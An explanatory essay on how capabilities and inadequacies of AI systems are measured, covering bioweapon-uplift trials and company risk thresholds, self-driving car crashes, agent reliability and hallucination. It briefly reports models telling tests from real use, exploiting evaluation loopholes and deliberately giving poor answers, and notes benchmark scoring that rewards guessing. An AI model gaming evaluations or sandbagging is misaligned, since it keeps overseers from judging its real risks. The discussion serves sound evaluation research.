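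An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when a tester alters details that matter to the task and stays the same when the tester alters details that do not. For example, if a tester suspects that a model memorised an attack from its training data, they can alter the flaw in the target program. The model was probably working on the problem if it adapts the attack, and probably repeating a text if it produces the old one.

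The test has limits. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there is nothing to hold constant. Testers may also not know how much they must reword a question before memory stops being a plausible explanation. Finally, two explanations can predict the same behaviour in every case anyone can try, and testers would then have to look inside the model to decide between them.

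Testers may also be tempted to dismiss bad answers as non-attempts. If they discarded every failure this way, they would count every model as capable of everything. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what counts as an attempt, and by claiming little when only a few attempts remain after the discards. Attempts are even harder to tell from non-attempts when a model deliberately gives poor answers.

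A more philosophical objection concerns a model that nobody could get to attempt a weapon design. If safety training worked perfectly, it might still be true that the model would produce a design if it tried, but it would be odd to say that it could. One reply is to count a model as capable only if it has a realistic chance of trying. The problem remains hypothetical as long as people keep finding jailbreaks.

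If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the product cannot help build a weapon, but the model inside it still can. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and goes to selected users. Anthropic tested for catastrophic risks on a configuration without the extra biology and cyber safeguards, which is sensible if the aim is to find out what the model can do.

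What a model can do also differs from what a person can do with it. A model might be unable to make working malware by itself and still allow an inexperienced programmer to make it. Or a model might be able to produce the right answer, but the user cannot get it out of the model or put it into practice. Because a language model cannot physically carry out laboratory work, most tests for biological weapons assess what a person could do with its help.

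### From threat model to decision

A full evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, what they would do and what currently stops them. AI may add to the money, skills and equipment an actor already has, and CSIS considers a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". How dangerous a model is can therefore depend on who uses it. A chatbot that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone with no centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear programme.

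Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a safe proxy task that needs some of the same skills, such as an exam, a written plan that experts grade, or harmless laboratory work. The choice of task greatly affects what the results show. CSIS cites an AISI study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Participants only had to write the protocol, not carry it out.

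The next step is elicitation, which means turning off safeguards, trying different prompts, supplying tools and allowing the model enough time and computing power. AISI measures computing power in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. To compare models over time, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task on its set of shorter cyber tests, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit. When AISI lifted the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Even the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on its ranges were probably too few to show the best Mythos Preview could do, since its performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

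Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release even with better prompts and bigger budgets.

The testers then need a comparison with people who lack the model. Otherwise they might blame a chatbot for knowledge that anyone could find with a search engine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect. This is an increase by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The effect did not appear on every test. On one set of long written virology questions,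 the group without models scored 0.582 and the group with them 0.534, a difference too small to mean much.

A threshold is the point at which help becomes too much, and it is best to set it before the results come in. Some thresholds are numerical. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a set of real engineering problems. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85%. Thresholds for weapons tend to use phrases such as "significantly help" instead of numbers, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

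Whether testers treat a capability as dangerous depends on who bears the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards without proof that a novice could succeed, which seems reasonable when the possible harm is a pandemic and the drawback is a filter that sometimes inconveniences biologists.

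### A null result from the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

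Hong and colleagues decided in advance to count how many people completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. The difference is far too small to be statistically significant, and it favors the group without models.

Some other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

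Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability of any benefit. The best guess is that the models were somewhat helpful, but they may have been slightly harmful, useless or quite helpful. The upper end of the interval is probably the most informative part, since it makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for these people and models.

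The trial's null result does not show that the models lacked the capability, because the trial could have missed a benefit that a government would want to know about. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. For the people who completed that sequence, the ratio between the groups could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

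The trial also tested novices using the models, rather than the models alone. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image to them. The models often answered some questions wrongly, and a beginner would have had trouble recognising the errors. Both groups said that YouTube had been more helpful than any single model. An expert might have got much more out of the same models. But participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so asking too few questions does not fully explain the novices' results.

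Some features of the design made success easier than it would be for a real criminal. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants could work on each task separately without having to link them into one process. Completing every task would therefore not show that a participant could set up a laboratory and do the whole job alone.

Finally, the trial covers the models of mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived partway through, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Models released in 2026 may be more helpful, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The results are still good evidence that high scores on biology tests do not translate directly into success in the laboratory.

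### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which require rare expertise. The company's reports from September and October 2026 reach the same pair of conclusions about each of its latest models, but for different reasons:

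| Model | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, novel weapons | Main grounds for the CB-2 finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as met | Not met | Experts found weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as met | Not met | Experts found the same weaknesses, along with errors that non-specialist users missed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as met | Not met | Anthropic estimates that it is well below Opus 5.5 in this area |
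| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as met | Not met | Anthropic estimates that it is well below all three models above |

Treating CB-1 as met is a weaker claim than saying that a model has met it. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1. It assumes that Mythos 5.1 does and applies filters accordingly. This assumption again reflects the burden of proof, and it does not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues. Nobody has publicly shown whether a novice with one of these models can make a known weapon.

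The CB-2 findings, by contrast, are that a model cannot do something well enough, so they depend on how hard the testers tried. The evidence for them is, in effect, a list of inadequacies. Opus 5.5 had few original ideas, and it sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on the abstracts of papers. A pharmaceutical company would complain about the same faults in a research assistant, so Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to fix them, and each fix could bring the model closer to the threshold.

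An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably does not meet CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. The conclusion rests mainly on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. They also criticize Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had brought in outsiders for other risks. For the smaller Haiku 5.5, Anthropic used only automated tests, on the grounds that it is not among the most advanced models.

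A verdict can also change because the threshold has changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification rather than a substantive revision, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company policies.

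There is some reason to doubt that description. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 summary of an earlier pair of models, Anthropic judged that they did not cross CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, that assessment would have been at least a strong case that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic has been more cautious than the new threshold requires. It restricts access to some biology research on Opus 5.5, which it says does not meet CB-2, but not on Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5.

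## How engineers establish an inadequacy such as a missed object on the road

One failure seldom shows that a system is inadequate, although one well-documented success can show that it has a dangerous capability. Everything fails occasionally, and even human drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. To call a self-driving car bad at avoiding people is to claim that it fails too often. To make that claim precise, engineers have to specify the task, the conditions in which the system should perform it, how often it fails, and what failure rate is acceptable.

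What counts as a failure depends on the task. "Detecting pedestrians" is too loose a description, because a car's sensors can register a person while its software classifies her as something else. "Not hitting pedestrians" is better, though it also depends on the brakes. The conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and lighting for which engineers designed the system, which they call its operational design domain. A car that cannot cope with a blizzard isn't inadequate if its operator doesn't drive it in snow.

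A failure rate also needs a denominator, because a 1% error rate per image is much less dangerous than a 1% error rate per pedestrian. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second. If the software misses a pedestrian in 1% of them, at random, it will nearly always detect her within a tenth of a second. If it never detects 1% of pedestrians, it will eventually kill someone.

Choosing the acceptable level of performance is a value judgement. People often compare self-driving cars with the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired, but one could reasonably expect the cars to match a sober, attentive driver instead. Laws seldom set a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy in high-risk systems.

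### Harm with no broken part

Traditional safety engineering looks for faults, such as a worn cable or a chip that fails in the heat. The standard ISO 26262 covers such faults in the electronics of cars. But a self-driving car can hit someone even when every part works as designed. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

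The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be a gap in the specification, as when designers never considered what the car should do about a person in a wheelchair chasing a dog, or a limit on performance, as when a camera cannot distinguish a pale lorry from a bright sky. A triggering condition is the driving circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as the pale lorry appearing on a bright day. For the wolf classifier that relied on snowy backgrounds, the triggering condition would be a wolf on grass.

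An insufficiency can stay hidden for years if its triggering condition is rare, so a car with no recorded failures may simply not have encountered that condition yet. Under ISO 21448, engineers therefore sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers can deal with a known hazard by improving the car or restricting where it drives. They search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests, but can never be sure they have found them all.

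Engineers can also use these terms to call a program insufficient for a street without deciding whether it is broken. They therefore don't have to settle whether software can malfunction, a question on which Floridi and colleagues disagree with de Haas and Houkes.

### The Tempe crash

The best documented example is a crash on 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a prototype, so the crash doesn't show how often current robotaxis fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

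The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. None of them reported a fault during the trip. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
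| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software mispredicted her path because its classification of her kept changing. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, but it discarded those positions each time the classification changed. Without them, it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic, as a car or a bicycle normally would. The discarded positions would have shown that she was walking across the road.

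The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Had the software continuously classified her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her speed and direction.

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Those limits give a stopping distance of roughly 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. A correct prediction at any point in the first three seconds after the radar detected the pedestrian would therefore have left enough time to stop.

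The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within those limits. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The company was worried about false alarms, because braking hard for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, is also dangerous. After that second, the car was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision, not if it could only reduce the force of impact. The car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and it hit her at 39 mph.

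The car, a Volvo, had built-in emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched this braking off whenever it took control. That left the operator as the main safeguard. From 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before, she was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators. People who monitor a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and the agency considered her distraction typical of this. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune,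 2019).

In ISO 21448's terms, the unstable classification was a performance limit, the missing allowance for jaywalkers was a gap in the specification, and a person pushing a bicycle across the road was a triggering condition. The disabled braking and the inattentive operator explain why a perception error led to a death. A prototype will make errors, and their danger depends on what else can prevent a collision.

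The NTSB showed how the failure came about without calculating how often the car failed to recognise pedestrians. It did not need a failure rate, because the same software would probably have failed again if another person had crossed in the same way. The rest of Uber's Volvo fleet ran the same software, so the problem was not limited to one car. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own assessment, but it could be tested.

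### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in several American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates more than 1,000 of them in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from freeways, effective 11 November 2026, because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one case, three robotaxis drove into a closed part of Route 101 near Burlingame.

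Waymo had already tried to fix this by pausing freeway rides in May and, in June, recalling nearly 3,900 cars whose software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after these corrections. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. This is relevant to the harm so far, but it doesn't address the complaint that failing to recognise a construction zone endangers the people working there. The DMV restricted the cars because of a risk source that had not yet led to an injury.

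The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether another repair worked, in an inquiry it opened on 9 November 2026. Waymo completed a software update in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for such incidents since March.

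In the school bus cases, NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove past it. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that a Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, identified floodwater as possibly too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. As in Tempe, the sensors had detected the hazard but the software mishandled the information, so these cars would have passed a test that measured only detection.

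Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road. NHTSA began investigating how it performs in poor visibility in October 2024. The agency has since recorded nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall. NHTSA (2026) says it will assess whether the system can detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver in time to respond. Glare and dust are the triggering conditions. The suspected insufficiency is partly that the cameras perform badly in these conditions and partly that the software fails to detect this. In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information on both.

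The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Nine crashes could be a very low rate or a high one, depending on how far those vehicles drove with the system on in glare, fog or dust. It can also be hard to establish whether the system was on. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this when Digital Trends described the case.

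Tesla's older Autopilot system has raised the same question about repairs as Waymo's school bus update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. Digital Trends points out that delivering an update to every car does not prove that the update worked.

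Published crash rates make the industry look safer than this list of incidents does. According to HeadTopics, Waymo claims, using its own figure, that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human-driven cars. Such comparisons depend heavily on whether the human drivers were on similar roads. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Tesla also claims its technology is safer than human drivers.

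The crash rates and the investigations can both be right. Most miles driven don't include a school bus or a construction zone, so a car could handle both badly and still have an excellent overall crash rate. That rate is the right measure for someone who wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce road deaths, but a road worker would want to know how often the cars drive into construction zones.

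### How many miles are enough

It takes a surprising amount of driving to show that a car is safe enough. Let p be the highest acceptable probability of a fatal failure per mile, and suppose that the risk is the same on every mile and that miles are independent. A car that fails at exactly this rate completes n miles without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need this probability to be no more than 5%:

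(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

The same arithmetic gives the 299 attempts that testers would need to rule out a success rate of one in a hundred, because ruling out a rare success is statistically the same problem as ruling out a rare failure.

In *Driving to safety*, written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They used an American fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, the figure reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

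That distance assumes that nobody dies. It grows if there are deaths during testing, or if the aim is to show that the cars are slightly safer than people. Kalra and Paddock put the upper end at hundreds of billions of miles and concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the cars had driven 560,000 miles there. Even if no one had died, that distance would have shown only that the fatality rate was below about 540 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 500 times the human rate. A long test programme without incident can therefore provide almost no useful evidence about the fatality rate.

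Less serious events are more common, so engineers can estimate their rate sooner. Three million miles without a crash are enough to rule out a rate of one crash per million miles. But a low rate of minor crashes is an imperfect guide to the rate of deaths, since a car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still fail in a rare situation that kills people. After a software update, a car is also, strictly speaking, a new system, so its makers have to argue that the miles driven before the update are still evidence of its safety.

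The formula also works for narrower tasks. If Waymo's cars had met 3,000 stopped school buses since March and passed none of them illegally, one could be 95% confident that they illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in a thousand encounters. Waymo's statement doesn't allow this calculation because it gives the number of citations but not the number of encounters, and citations leave out violations that went unnoticed.

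### Once in ten and ten out of ten

An attacker using Claude Mythos Preview, which finished AISI's simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts, needs only one success. If the job were to protect the network, and every attempt had to succeed, the relevant formula would be

P(success every time) = p^k,

where p is now the chance of success and k is again the number of attempts. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, the result is about 6 in a million. The model passes easily as a capable attacker and fails completely as a product, although its chance of success has not changed.

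| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

Raising a system's success rate from 90% to 99% hardly helps an attacker who has ten attempts and needs only one to work, but it helps a great deal when someone needs ten good results in a row. A system would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time to have a 97% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

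Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. A system with a 30% chance of success on every attempt averages the same accuracy as one that always solves three tasks in ten and always fails the other seven. Repeating a task would not change the second system's result, and a user could learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure that difference in AI agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required skills such as browsing the web and handling files, and another simulated customer service for an airline. The airline set had 50 tasks, but they kept only 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest, which could make a reliable model look unreliable.

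They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail on purpose. They also changed details such as date formats and asked the models how confident they were in their work. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs turn out alike
- robustness to changes in wording and conditions
- predictability, or whether a model's confidence matches its success
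- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are

One of the measures, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the model completed the task. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs score only 0.36.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and rewording an instruction could still make some of them fail. They handled broken tools better than paraphrases, although a paraphrase might seem the easier problem. Newer models also estimated their chances of success more accurately on average and broke fewer rules, but on the general tasks they became no better at telling their successes from their failures.

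The lag is probably real, but the formula may exaggerate it. A model that always fails a task scores 1 for outcome consistency, and its score drops to 0 if it improves to solving the task half the time. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs, but some of the effect could come from small models failing every time. Most models also scored near the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, which left little room for improvement. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each.

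Measuring reliability separately is still useful because how reliable a system needs to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does damage, whereas an airline passenger may find out about a wrongly cancelled booking at the gate.

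### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

A system can be unsafe even when all its parts work reliably, as Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while safety depends on how the parts work together and with the people around them. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs and software each did what their designers intended, but the legs most likely sent a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as contact with the ground and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

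Parts of the Tempe crash fit her argument well. Uber's one-second delay and the switch that turned off Volvo's emergency braking both worked as designed. The companies used the switch because running Volvo's system alongside Uber's could have created new dangers. The two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

A system can also be safe with an unreliable part if another part compensates for it. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse, but they did not depend on Uber's software classifying her correctly. Uber later made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was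 driving.

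## Why false statements by AI fall in both categories

False statements fall under both AI capabilities and AI inadequacies because the label describes what a system produced, not why. For example, a chatbot might tell a patient that the daily limit for a drug is 400 mg when it is 40 mg. The patient would see the same sentence whether the model had never learned the correct figure or had learned it but gave a wrong one because the drug's seller told it to.

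A model can arrive at the wrong dose by at least five routes. To classify them, it helps to ask whether the model could have given the truth and whether anyone wanted the falsehood:

| How the model arrives at the wrong dose | Could it have given the truth? | Did anyone want the falsehood? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the fact | No, but it could have admitted that it did not know | No | Inadequacy |
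| It guesses, because its training rewarded guessing | Sometimes, and it could also have expressed doubt | No, but its developers wanted high test scores | Inadequacy, in the form of a bad propensity |
| It repeats a common human error | Sometimes | No | Inadequacy that comes from skilful imitation |
| It states what it does not believe, under pressure | Yes | Usually | Capability for whoever applies the pressure, inadequacy for the patient |
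| It writes fiction or disinformation on request | Usually | Yes | Capability |

Taxonomies that sort by intent distinguish false statements only by whether someone wanted them, so they group ignorance, guessing and imitation together, although these have different causes.

### Missing facts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact when the user hasn't asked for fiction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

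Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn a birthday by seeing it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species just once has probably missed many others.

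Their more general result is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The language model can serve as the judge. If there are E possible falsehoods, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

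G ≥ 2M − V/E − δ.

G is the share of the model's statements that are false, M is the share of quiz statements the judge gets wrong, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces the statements the judge accepts and how often they occur in the training text.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a tenth of all the falsehoods, each of those has a probability above 1/E, so they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. If the judge rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text, then a tenth of the model's output, give or take δ, must also be statements the judge rejects. True statements can account for at most V/E of the model's output within that share, and the rest of the share is false. The falsehoods from the two kinds of mistake do not overlap, so their shares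 can be added. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the quiz.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is tiny. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities. So if the judge gets 10% of the quiz wrong, the model produces falsehoods about 20% of the time.

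This does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of human language. Their bound applies to models that imitate the distribution of text, before developers refine them.

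A model sometimes answers wrongly because it lacks a method, not a fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Counting letters is awkward for models because they process text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D.

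A fact can also go out of date. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The chatbots were usually right, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report on the results by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini once wrongly gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, because it subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August but didn't subtract that day's arrivals.

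These false statements are inadequacies because no one wanted them. They also depend on a capability, since a chatbot's ignorance would seldom mislead anyone if it could not produce a plausible answer. If a chatbot admits that it does not know a dose, the patient can ask a pharmacist, but an invented dose may put her in hospital. Chris Morris, chief executive of Full Fact, thought the main problem was that right, outdated and wrong answers all came in the same confident tone.

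### Why models guess

Developers refine a pretrained model in a stage called post-training, when they could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a guess might earn the point, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says so when it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

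They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and then deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model has confidence c in its answer, the expected score is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t.

Suppose the chatbot is 60% confident that the daily limit is 400 mg. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, evidently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) The expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to say that it does not know. When errors cost nothing, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. Other thresholds give the following results:

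| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, so whether it should answer depends only on the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other benchmarks reward guessing. They also want benchmarks to state the threshold openly. Otherwise, a model that answers less often and one that answers more often would each be suited to a different hidden penalty, and nobody could say which was better.

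The arithmetic shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues also argue that grading explains why today's models guess as much as they do, but they do not test this in an experiment. The claim is plausible, since developers compete on these scores. If it is right, the fault lies partly in the design of the training, as it does when any other reward encourages unwanted behaviour.

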